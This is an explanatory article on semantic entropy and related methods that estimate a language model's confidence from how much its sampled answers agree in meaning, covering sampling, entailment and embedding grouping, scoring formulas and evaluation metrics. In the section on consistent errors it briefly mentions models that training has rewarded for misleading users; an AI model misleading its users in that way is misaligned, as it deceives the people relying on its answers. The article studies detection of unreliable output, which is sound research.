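# Measuring a language model's confidence by whether its sampled answers mean the same thing

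## Asking the same question many times

A large language model is a program that continues text partly by chance. When asked the same question ten times, it may give ten answers that mean the same thing in different words, or ten that contradict one another. Researchers measure the model's confidence by how much these answers agree in meaning. They treat agreement as a sign that the answer is probably right and disagreement as a warning. The best-known such measure is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) defined for free-form answers to questions.

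The measure needs no answer key, so it works on questions whose answers nobody has checked. But it shows only whether the model's answers agree with each other, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How a model draws an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters long on average according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a complete answer *s* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

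p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

A sampled answer is a complete answer produced by randomly drawing one token at a time according to the model's probabilities. The probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a different draw early on can change the entire rest of the answer.

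Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. For two candidate tokens, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same at temperature 1, become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-K keeps only the K most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus sampling) keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p.

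A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, attributes this variation to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different sums, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes the company's test, in which 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, which first diverged around the 103rd token. With arithmetic routines that ignore the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Measures of agreement don't rely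 on this hardware effect, because they deliberately sample answers at a temperature well above zero.

Users of the newest commercial models have lost some control over sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-K. Users can still ask these models a question many times and compare the answers, but only at a temperature the company chose. With GPT-6 Astra, they also have no token probabilities, so they can only count how many answers share each meaning.

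### Wording and meaning

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats using natural logarithms, or 1 bit using base 2. Papers in this field use both units.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate a problem with applying entropy to language. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If each wording counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or 0.94. But the first two answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9, so the entropy by meaning is 0.095 + 0.230, or 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome"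 instead, the entropy by wording would still be 0.94, while the entropy by meaning would rise to 0.94. Entropy by wording is therefore the same for a model with two phrasings of one answer and a model with two different answers, even though the second model is much less certain of its answer.

Longer answers make this worse, since a full sentence has many more paraphrases than a single word. Every extra token also multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers look improbable whether or not the model is uncertain. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kuhn and colleagues found that this had some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

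Token probabilities can also overstate a model's confidence. When a model writes out its reasoning before its final answer (its chain of thought), and the reasoning ends with "so the total is 40", the token "40" in the final answer is nearly certain, even if the step that led to 40 was doubtful. If the model had taken a different step at that point, it would have given a different answer with the same near certainty.

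*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a case from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose the wrong answer, "D", with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five sampled answers to the same question were D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. That was high enough for the system to pass the question to a larger model, which correctly answered "B". Five draws from a distribution that gives "D" a probability above 0.999 would almost never vary this much, so the samples presumably came from a different setting than the first answer, which may explain part of the difference in entropy.

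### Sample, group, score

Semantic entropy and its relatives all follow the same procedure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" as an example. Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and its target is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. With invented counts, the procedure runs as follows:

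1. **Sample.** Draw several answers to the same prompt, say ten.
2. **Group.** Sort them into meaning groups, sets of answers that say the same thing. This takes an equivalence rule, usually a test of whether each answer entails the other. Suppose that seven answers amount to "G12C" and three to "G12D".
3. **Score.** Turn the groups into a number. The top-group share, the fraction of answers in the largest group, is 0.7. The entropy of the shares 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.61.

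Discrete semantic entropy is computed from counts alone, as here. The original version weights each answer by its token probabilities instead.

The score describes the model's answers to a question as a group, but a user normally wants to know about one answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore draw one more answer at a temperature of 0.1 and treat it as the model's best attempt. They mark that answer right or wrong, then test whether the variation in meaning among the ten other answers, drawn at temperature 1, predicted the mark.

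The idea grew out of work on translation and speech recognition. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, wanted to measure the entropy over every sentence such a system could produce. A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L sequences of length L, too many to list, so they estimated the entropy from the system's actual outputs. They used an ensemble of several versions of a model and treated every distinct string as a distinct outcome. Kuhn and colleagues used a single model, because training several large ones is often too expensive, and grouped its answers by meaning. They tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on trivia questions and questions about a given passage.

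The 2024 paper, published in *Nature*, brought the method to a wide audience. It used newer models (LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral and GPT-4), introduced the discrete version, and extended the method to whole paragraphs by breaking them into separate claims. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, adds that bugs in the handling of tokens had made the 2023 results look much worse than they should have. Every model in the two papers predates 2025, so the results don't show how well the method works on current systems. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes research on uncertainty in language models as fast-growing and still largely heuristic.

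### Confabulations and consistent errors

People call almost any false output from a language model a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues think the word groups together failures with different causes, and they focus on one they call confabulation. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so it changes when someone asks the question again. For example, if the correct answer is "G12C" and a model outputs "G12C" on some runs and "G12D" on others under identical instructions, the "G12D" answers are confabulations. OATML's practical test is to ask again with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random draws, and see whether the answer changes.

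A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time. The model may have learned a common misconception from its training text, or a faulty way of reasoning that leads to the same wrong result on every run. *Semantic Energy* (2025) includes a case in which all five sampled answers to a question were wrong and meant the same thing. Their semantic entropy was zero, the same as for five correct answers. Refining the grouping cannot help, because the answers do agree. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors, nor cases in which training has rewarded a model for misleading its users. The score's usefulness on a given set of questions therefore depends on what share of the model's errors are confabulations, which can differ between models.

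### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Answers can also differ when nothing is wrong with the model. Statisticians separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the world itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the textbook example of a fair coin flip, where more data cannot improve on a forecast of 50% heads. In language, a common source of aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) give the example "When did the series The Office end?", which has one answer for the British series and another for the American one. A model that knows both dates may well give each some of the time. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) gives questions with several equally correct answers as another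 source.

If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask which series the user means, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the system should look the answer up or admit doubt. The system cannot tell from high semantic entropy which of these to do.

Whether semantic entropy measures one kind or the other is a matter of some dispute. *Semantic Energy* holds that it reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not separate the two, yet they describe the errors that they detect as the result of a lack of knowledge. The formula that Malinin and Gales use helps to sort this out:

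epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the models' averaged prediction − average entropy of each model's own prediction

Suppose one model is certain of "Paris" and another is certain of "Rome". Their averaged prediction is an even split with entropy 0.69, and each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole 0.69 is epistemic. If both models instead split evenly between the two cities, the formula gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. With a single model the two terms are always equal, so the epistemic part is always zero, and *Semantic Energy* is right under this formula.

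But a model that never learned what sotorasib targets will tend to spread its probability over several plausible proteins, and that spread comes from ignorance, however it is classified. Nahum and colleagues describe scores of this type as mixing the two kinds of uncertainty, which seems the most accurate description. The score misses ignorance that leads the model to make a single confident guess.

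### Ways of testing a score

To test a confidence score, researchers collect questions with known answers, mark the model's answers, and compare the marks with the scores. Low semantic entropy counts as high confidence. Three measures are common for this comparison.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The same measure works for any sorting into two classes. For example, when Nahum and colleagues tried to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, their best method reached an AUROC of 0.63, not far above chance, which suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate.

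The second measure, AURAC, simulates a system that can refuse the questions it is least certain about. Plotting the system's accuracy on the remaining questions at every cut-off gives a curve, and AURAC is the area under it. AURAC is closer than AUROC to what a user would experience, but it also depends on the model's underlying accuracy, so AURAC values for different models are hard to compare.

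A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. AUROC and AURAC don't test calibration because they use only the order of the scores, not their values. Each row in the invented table below represents a hundred answers.

| Answers | Marked | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | all correct | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 101–200 | all correct | 0.97 | 0.50 |
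| 201–300 | all wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 301–400 | all wrong | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, and a system that refused to answer the lower-scoring half of the questions would make no mistakes. But its average confidence is 0.96 when only half of the answers are right, and every answer it scores 0.95 is wrong. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because half of the answers it scores 0.50 are correct, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for choosing among answers. Score A's defect is less serious because, with some examples marked correct or wrong, one can convert its values into accurate probabilities while keeping their order. Relabelling score B's values would not help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

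The same gap occurs in real systems. In *A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict sequences from images and estimated probabilities by repeated sampling. The estimates discriminated well between outcomes but could be badly calibrated until the researchers changed the training.

Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over measures of calibration because calibration needs the total probability of every possible way of stating the correct answer. A language model assigns a probability to one particular string, and nobody can list all the strings that state the same answer. Counting sampled answers partly avoids this difficulty, since the top-group share estimates such a total for the model's most common answer. Semantic entropy is not a probability (with ten answers it ranges from 0 to 2.3), so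 it has to be converted into one before its calibration can be measured.

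## Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing

In the sotorasib example, a person can sort the ten answers by eye. Software that scores thousands of questions needs an equivalence rule, and mistakes in applying it can raise or lower the score. If all ten answers agree but the software puts one in its own group, discrete semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If it merges seven "G12C" answers with three "G12D" answers, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0, and the model appears certain even though its answers conflict.

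### Two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues define meaning groups through an equivalence relation, which is a relation with three properties:

- **Reflexive:** every answer means the same as itself.
- **Symmetric:** if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- **Transitive:** if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

A relation with all three properties sorts any set of answers into non-overlapping groups in exactly one way. Sameness of meaning has these properties, but software can't check it directly. Kuhn and colleagues therefore test for entailment, and count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. Entailment must hold in both directions because a specific statement also entails a vaguer one. For example, "She was born in Lyon" entails "She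 was born in France", but not the other way round.

The comparison has to include the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing on its own. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues give their classifier the question with the first answer, a separator, and then the question with the second answer. The classifier labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They then swap the two answers and run the classifier again.

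### The grouping algorithm

The algorithm takes the sampled answers one at a time:

1. The first answer starts the first group.
2. The software compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, in both directions.
3. If both directions come out as entailment, the answer joins that group.
4. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no answers remain.

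Comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group saves work. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the algorithm makes only nine comparisons if all ten agree, and needs all 45 only if they all differ. In the 2023 experiments, ten answers to a trivia question formed fewer than four groups on average, even when the model got the question wrong. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses this method, with the same type of classifier and one representative per group.

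This shortcut relies on transitivity, meaning that a new answer that matches a group's first member should also match the others. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, describes equivalence rules as symmetric and transitive, but a classifier that makes mistakes doesn't guarantee this. The score can therefore depend on the order in which the software reads the answers. Suppose a lenient classifier matches A ("around 1990") with B ("the early 1990s"), and B with C ("around 1993"), but not A with C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A, but C fails to match A and starts its own group, giving two groups and an entropy of 0.64. If they arrive in the order B, A, C, both A and C match B, giving one group and an entropy of 0.

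Other rules for joining a group change the problem but don't remove it. The table shows the entropy each rule gives for the same three answers.

| Rule | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Order A, C, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the first member | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Match any member | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Match every member | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Merge all linked answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the diversity of claims in model outputs, lets a claim join a group if it matches any member. The researchers then ran a second procedure to break up the larger groups. *HEDGE* (2025), which covers questions about images, merges all answers connected by a chain of matches. The order of the answers then doesn't affect the result, but a single wrong match can join two large groups, so the method also filters out contradictions. The most cautious rule requires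 a match with every member. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) found irrelevant answers grouped together and suggests that relying on one member makes wrong merges easier. Order still matters under the cautious rule. If B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other, B joins whichever of them arrives first.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that the groups can depend on the order of the answers, but noticed no problem when they inspected them. *Functional Entropy* (2026) measured the effect, though on computer code rather than ordinary language. The researchers shuffled ten answers to each problem ten times and recomputed three scores for two models on Python and SQL problems. AUROC barely changed. The correlation between runs was above 0.82 in all twelve combinations of score, model and language, and above 0.94 in ten of them. Some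 of the remaining variation may have come from the judge, a language model whose output can differ from run to run. Order therefore seems to matter little for results averaged over many questions, but it can still affect whether a system flags a particular answer.

### How accurate the judges are

The original method compared answers using DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs to recognise entailment. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets. The model's output matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% on CoQA (questions about a given passage). But at a sampling temperature of 1.5, its accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61%. Many answers at that temperature were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and it is unclear what it would mean for two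 such answers to have the same meaning.

A general language model can do the same job when prompted. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer entailed the second, with the same three labels the classifier uses. They chose it for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with human raters' and led to good error detection. In their blog post, they call this option simpler but somewhat more expensive, and say that comparing two answers is much easier for a model than answering the original question.

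McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several judges on the same answers. They collected 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and drew 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. One person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each judge's grouping matched that person's, with separate figures for questions whose answers had several meanings and questions whose answers all had the same meaning. The embedding rows use a method, explained below, that groups answers by a measure of distance.

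| Judge | Several meanings | One meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small entailment classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, strict threshold (0.05) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, loose threshold (0.15) | 0.66 | 0.76 |

When all the answers have one meaning, every pair should match, so 0.80 means that GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated a fifth of the pairs. Those errors give the model being measured a positive entropy even on questions where its answers all had the same meaning. The small classifier made about half as many of these errors even though it didn't see the question, so including the question may matter less when answers are full sentences. On questions whose answers had several meanings, GPT-4o-mini scored higher (0.72 against 0.64) on another measure, how much one grouping reveals about the other. The comparison used a single human annotator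 and a small set of questions, so it doesn't settle which judge is better, but it does show that the larger model was not clearly worth its extra cost.

Whole lists of answers are harder to judge than pairs. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and a language model each grouped the answers in 100 lists of five by meaning and gave each list a confidence score. The paper calls the model a robust stand-in for human grouping, but its score matched the experts' agreed score on 66% of the lists. It was within one point on 91%. Versions of the model with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters tracked the experts' scores about equally well.

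For very short answers, judging meaning may not help. *Anchor and Check* (2026) groups answers to two sets of factual questions by exact match after normalising the text, so any paraphrase counts as a different answer. Replacing exact match with a small entailment classifier lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relies on agreement. Answers of one or two words leave few paraphrases for the classifier to catch, and a wrong merge can change the sizes of several groups. The paper limits this finding to the classifier it tested. Still, exact match is a baseline that any more elaborate rule for short answers ought to beat.

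### Grouping by distance

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar numbers. Software can group answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of testing entailment. The simplest version links any two answers whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold. In McCabe and colleagues' test, loosening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 cut agreement with the human grouping from 0.82 to 0.66 on questions with several meanings.

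In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embed each answer together with the question, then try different numbers of groups, each built around one of the actual answers. They discard any grouping that contains a group whose members lie too far from its central answer. They choose among the rest by weighing how compact the groups are against how far apart they lie, while avoiding extra groups that bring little improvement.

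The new method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of four models and five question sets. Averaged over all 20, its gain over semantic entropy with entailment grouping was only about 0.005, while the reported uncertainty of each result was 0.02 to 0.04. On arithmetic word problems, it did worse than entailment grouping for three of the four models, perhaps because embeddings place "14" and "15" close together even though they are different answers. Numerical answers need their own rules. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Gemma systems from before 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

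Unlike entailment grouping, the method also needs answers already marked right or wrong. Raveendran and colleagues used them to tune two thresholds for each model and question set, choosing the values with the best AUROC. Some of the small gain may come from that tuning. The procedure they describe also splits the answers into at least two groups unless their embeddings are practically identical. Ten differently worded answers with the same meaning would therefore get an entropy above zero, when it should be zero.

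The case that embeddings save computation is also modest. The software embeds ten answers once each, whereas entailment grouping can take up to 90 runs of a classifier (45 pairs in two directions). But Raveendran and colleagues report no running times, and grouping with a small classifier already takes little computation. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that comparing one pair takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. Most of the computation goes into sampling the answers, and embeddings don't reduce that. A clearer benefit is that researchers can see why the software grouped the answers as it did, by looking up the central answer of each group and its distance from the others.

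*What and Whose Knowledge?* combines the two approaches by using embeddings to find the claims most similar to a given claim, then running the entailment test only on those. This makes sense for large collections, where testing every pair would be slow, but it saves little time with ten answers.

### Dates and body parts

Some grouping errors come from the format of an answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard classifiers often fail to match "20" with "twenty", and that they wrongly match nearby dates such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". The researchers fixed both problems by converting numbers to digits and dates to a standard format before grouping.

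Farquhar and colleagues report a harder case. They asked the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups. The resulting entropy was high enough to flag the answer as a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and the reference answer was "1998". The classifier applied two-way entailment correctly, but the rule drew a distinction that probably didn't matter for the question.

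The opposite error occurred with the question "Encephalitis is an inflammation of what?", where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. The central nervous system also includes the spinal cord, and that difference matters for this question. Merging the two answers hides a disagreement and makes the model look more certain than it was.

Farquhar and colleagues used a looser "non-defeating" rule in their experiment checking claims in biographies written by GPT-4. Two answers match under this rule if they don't contradict each other and at least one entails the other. They introduced it because DeBERTa, which worked best in that experiment, misses more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* also accepts entailment in one direction, on the grounds that an answer with extra detail can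 still contain the same relevant information.

The looser rule would put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in one group, which is correct for the BSkyB question. But it would also wrongly merge "brain" with "central nervous system", since an inflammation of the brain is an inflammation of part of the central nervous system, and neither answer contradicts the other. Both pairs have the same logical form, a specific answer and a vaguer one, so no rule based only on entailment and contradiction can merge the dates and still keep "brain" and "central nervous system" separate.

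The looser rule is also not transitive, even with a perfect judge. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers form one group and the entropy is 0, but if "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 May 1998" gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64. A perfect judge would remove this order dependence under two-way entailment, but not under the looser rule.

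### How fine the groups should be

Suppose a model answers the BSkyB question ten times, giving "1 October 1998" four times, "1998" three times, "October 1998" twice and "1999" once. Two-way entailment sorts these answers into four groups, with an entropy of 1.28. Grouping by year makes two groups, with an entropy of 0.33, and grouping by decade makes one, with an entropy of 0. Merging groups never raises the entropy, so a coarser rule always makes the model look at least as certain as a finer one.

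How finely to distinguish answers depends on what the person asking wants to know. "1998" fully answers "In which year?" but is incomplete as an answer to "On what date?" It is reasonable to separate two answers only if the difference could affect whether they count as correct. Researchers who test a score against reference answers can group answers by the same standard they use to mark them. A system in everyday use has no reference answer, so someone has to set the standard in advance.

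*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes the grouping of open-ended answers as "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings can be valid at different levels of detail. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini all the answers to a question at once and asked it to group them by clinical meaning. The prompt told it to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. These instructions conflict for two different drugs of the same class, such as two statins, so GPT-5-mini has to choose between them. The researchers checked 50 of the resulting groups and found that the answers within each were similar. Such a check can reveal answers that were wrongly grouped together, but not answers that were wrongly separated.

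*Calibrated?* argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping of answers, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair when the same rule applies to every answer and the aim is to rank questions by uncertainty. Even then, a rule that splits dates too finely will make questions about dates rank as more uncertain than the rest. The argument is weaker when a system refuses to answer questions whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, because changing the rule can move a question across that threshold even though the model's answers stay the same.

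The part of the system that determines how finely to distinguish meanings is often hidden from users. An entailment classifier's distinctions come largely from the people who labelled its training sentences, who were not thinking about medicine or broadcasting. With a prompted model, the distinctions depend on both the researcher's prompt and how the model interprets it. With embeddings, they depend on the threshold. Some methods score how similar answers are instead of drawing a sharp boundary, but they still need a measure of how much each difference counts. Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend that anyone who uses semantic entropy in a product check real examples from their own use case.

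## Turning groups of answers into a confidence score

Suppose one of the seven "G12C" answers in the sotorasib example had been "EGFR", a different protein. The ten answers would then form three groups, of six, three and one, with a discrete semantic entropy of 0.90 nats and a top-group share of 0.6. Researchers have used the number of groups, the entropy and the top-group share as confidence scores. These scores usually rank questions in much the same order, but which one to use depends on what the system will do with the answer.

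### Semantic entropy from token probabilities

The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the ways of stating it. For a prompt *x* and a meaning group *c*, it is

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every answer *s* in *c*

where p(s | x) is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over every possible meaning *c*

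In practice, the software estimates both sums from the answers it has sampled. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used this estimate:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/m) Σ ln p(Cᵢ | x)

Here C₁ to Cₘ are the m groups found among the sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated sampling. But the printed formula averages over distinct groups, which makes the estimate biased. An average over the sampled answers would be unbiased, since a common meaning would count every time it came up. Suppose the true probabilities of the three meanings are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that the true entropy is 0.90. The values of −ln p are then 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. Their average is 0.90 over the ten answers but 1.34 over the three groups, where "EGFR" counts as much as "G12C".

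The 2024 paper replaced this estimate with a normalised one:

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ), where P(Cᵢ) = p(Cᵢ | x) / Σ p(Cⱼ | x)

The second sum runs over all the groups, so the P values add up to one. The new estimate weights each logarithm by its group's probability, so a rare meaning can no longer dominate the result. Farquhar and colleagues report that the change gave much better results, although in theory the two estimates should have the same expected value. The new estimate is also zero whenever all the answers have the same meaning. In that case, the old one would give an entropy of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, if the sampled wordings had a total probability of 0.4.

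### Length normalisation

An answer of three tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.73. An answer of twenty such tokens has a probability of 0.12. The short answer would get six times the weight of the long one, even though the model was equally sure of every token. Length normalisation, the averaging of log-probabilities mentioned earlier, removes this difference. It replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

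p̃(s | x) = exp[(1/N) Σ ln p(sᵢ | earlier tokens, x)]

N is the number of tokens in the answer. Both answers now get 0.9.

Length normalisation assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this can fail on trivia questions, where the correct answer is usually a word or two and a long answer may well signal uncertainty. In their experiments, normalising for length made a large difference on CoQA, whose reference answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA.

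The geometric means can add up to more than one because they are not probabilities of separate outcomes. Suppose the ten sotorasib answers all have different wordings, and the normalised value is 0.8 for each "G12C" answer, 0.5 for each "G12D" answer and 0.3 for the "EGFR" answer. The group totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3. Putting these totals straight into the entropy formula gives −7.8, but entropy cannot be negative. Dividing each total by their sum, 6.6, gives 0.727, 0.227 and 0.045, with an entropy of 0.71. This is lower than the 0.90 from counting because the most common answer also had the highest token probabilities.

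Renormalising hides how much total probability the sampled answers covered. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) objects that one group can get a large share even when every group has a tiny probability. For example, totals of 0.004 and 0.001 become 0.8 and 0.2, which looks like a confident answer. The paper instead keeps the raw totals and drops any group below 0.1. But with 20 sampled answers per question, about a tenth of the groups had a raw total of 1 or more, so the raw totals aren't probabilities either. The objection is also weaker for long answers, because their exact wording is always improbable.

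### Counting instead of weighting

Discrete semantic entropy uses the same formula with P(Cᵢ) = nᵢ / M, where nᵢ is the number of answers in group Cᵢ and M is the number of sampled answers. Likely answers come up more often in the sample, so the counts alone estimate the probability of each meaning, though a small sample can miss rare meanings.

Counting answers seems to work nearly as well as weighting them. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, compared the two versions on 60 combinations of model and question set. For the two largest post-trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, the versions' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 on each of five question sets. The discrete version had the higher AUROC in 70% of the 60 combinations, but the weighted version had the higher AURAC in 85%. One possible reason for the AURAC result is that ten answers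 can form only 42 different combinations of group sizes, so many questions get the same discrete score, and a system that refuses its least certain questions has no way to choose among tied ones. All of these models date from before 2025.

### When the scores disagree

| Group shares | Semantic entropy | Top-group share | Number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 3 |
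| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.6 | 5 |

The model is more confident in the second row than in the third by entropy, but less confident by top-group share. Entropy, unlike top-group share, depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. Two sets of answers can have the same entropy and very different top-group shares. If one answer comes up four times and six others once each, the entropy is 1.75. It is also 1.75 if four answers come up twice each and two come up once each, but the top-group share falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

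The number of groups is a cruder score, since ten answers split nine to one score the same as ten split five to five. Kuhn and colleagues tested it on a 30-billion-parameter OPT model. Its AUROC was 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) includes another option, the gap between the two largest shares, which is 0.3 in the sotorasib example. Kuhn and colleagues had tried a similar gap between the model's two most probable strings, without grouping them by meaning, and got an AUROC of only 0.54 on CoQA. One problem was that the two strings were often paraphrases, such as "Thomas Edison." and "Edison."

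Disagreements between entropy and top-group share may be rare in practice. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled final answers after each step of a chain of thought and checked whether the model's uncertainty fell at every step. Replacing entropy with top-group share changed the result for only two of 300 chains. In those two, entropy and top-group share rose together, as they would in a move from the second row of the table to the third. The comparison is coarse, though, because each chain gets only a yes or a no.

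### Matching the score to the decision

If a system will give the most common answer, and all wrong answers are equally bad, top-group share is the natural score. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) derive this from decision theory in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. Suppose each group's share were the probability that it contains the true answer. Choosing a group with share p would then be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the best choice is the largest group, and its risk of error is one minus its share. For the sotorasib answers, that risk is 0.4, but the real error rate could be quite different if the shares are poorly calibrated.

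If only one meaning is correct, the share of sampled answers that are correct cannot exceed the top-group share, whether or not the model is well calibrated. A top-group share of 0.3 therefore means that at least 70% of the sampled answers are wrong. When the share is 1, the answers all mean the same thing but may all be wrong.

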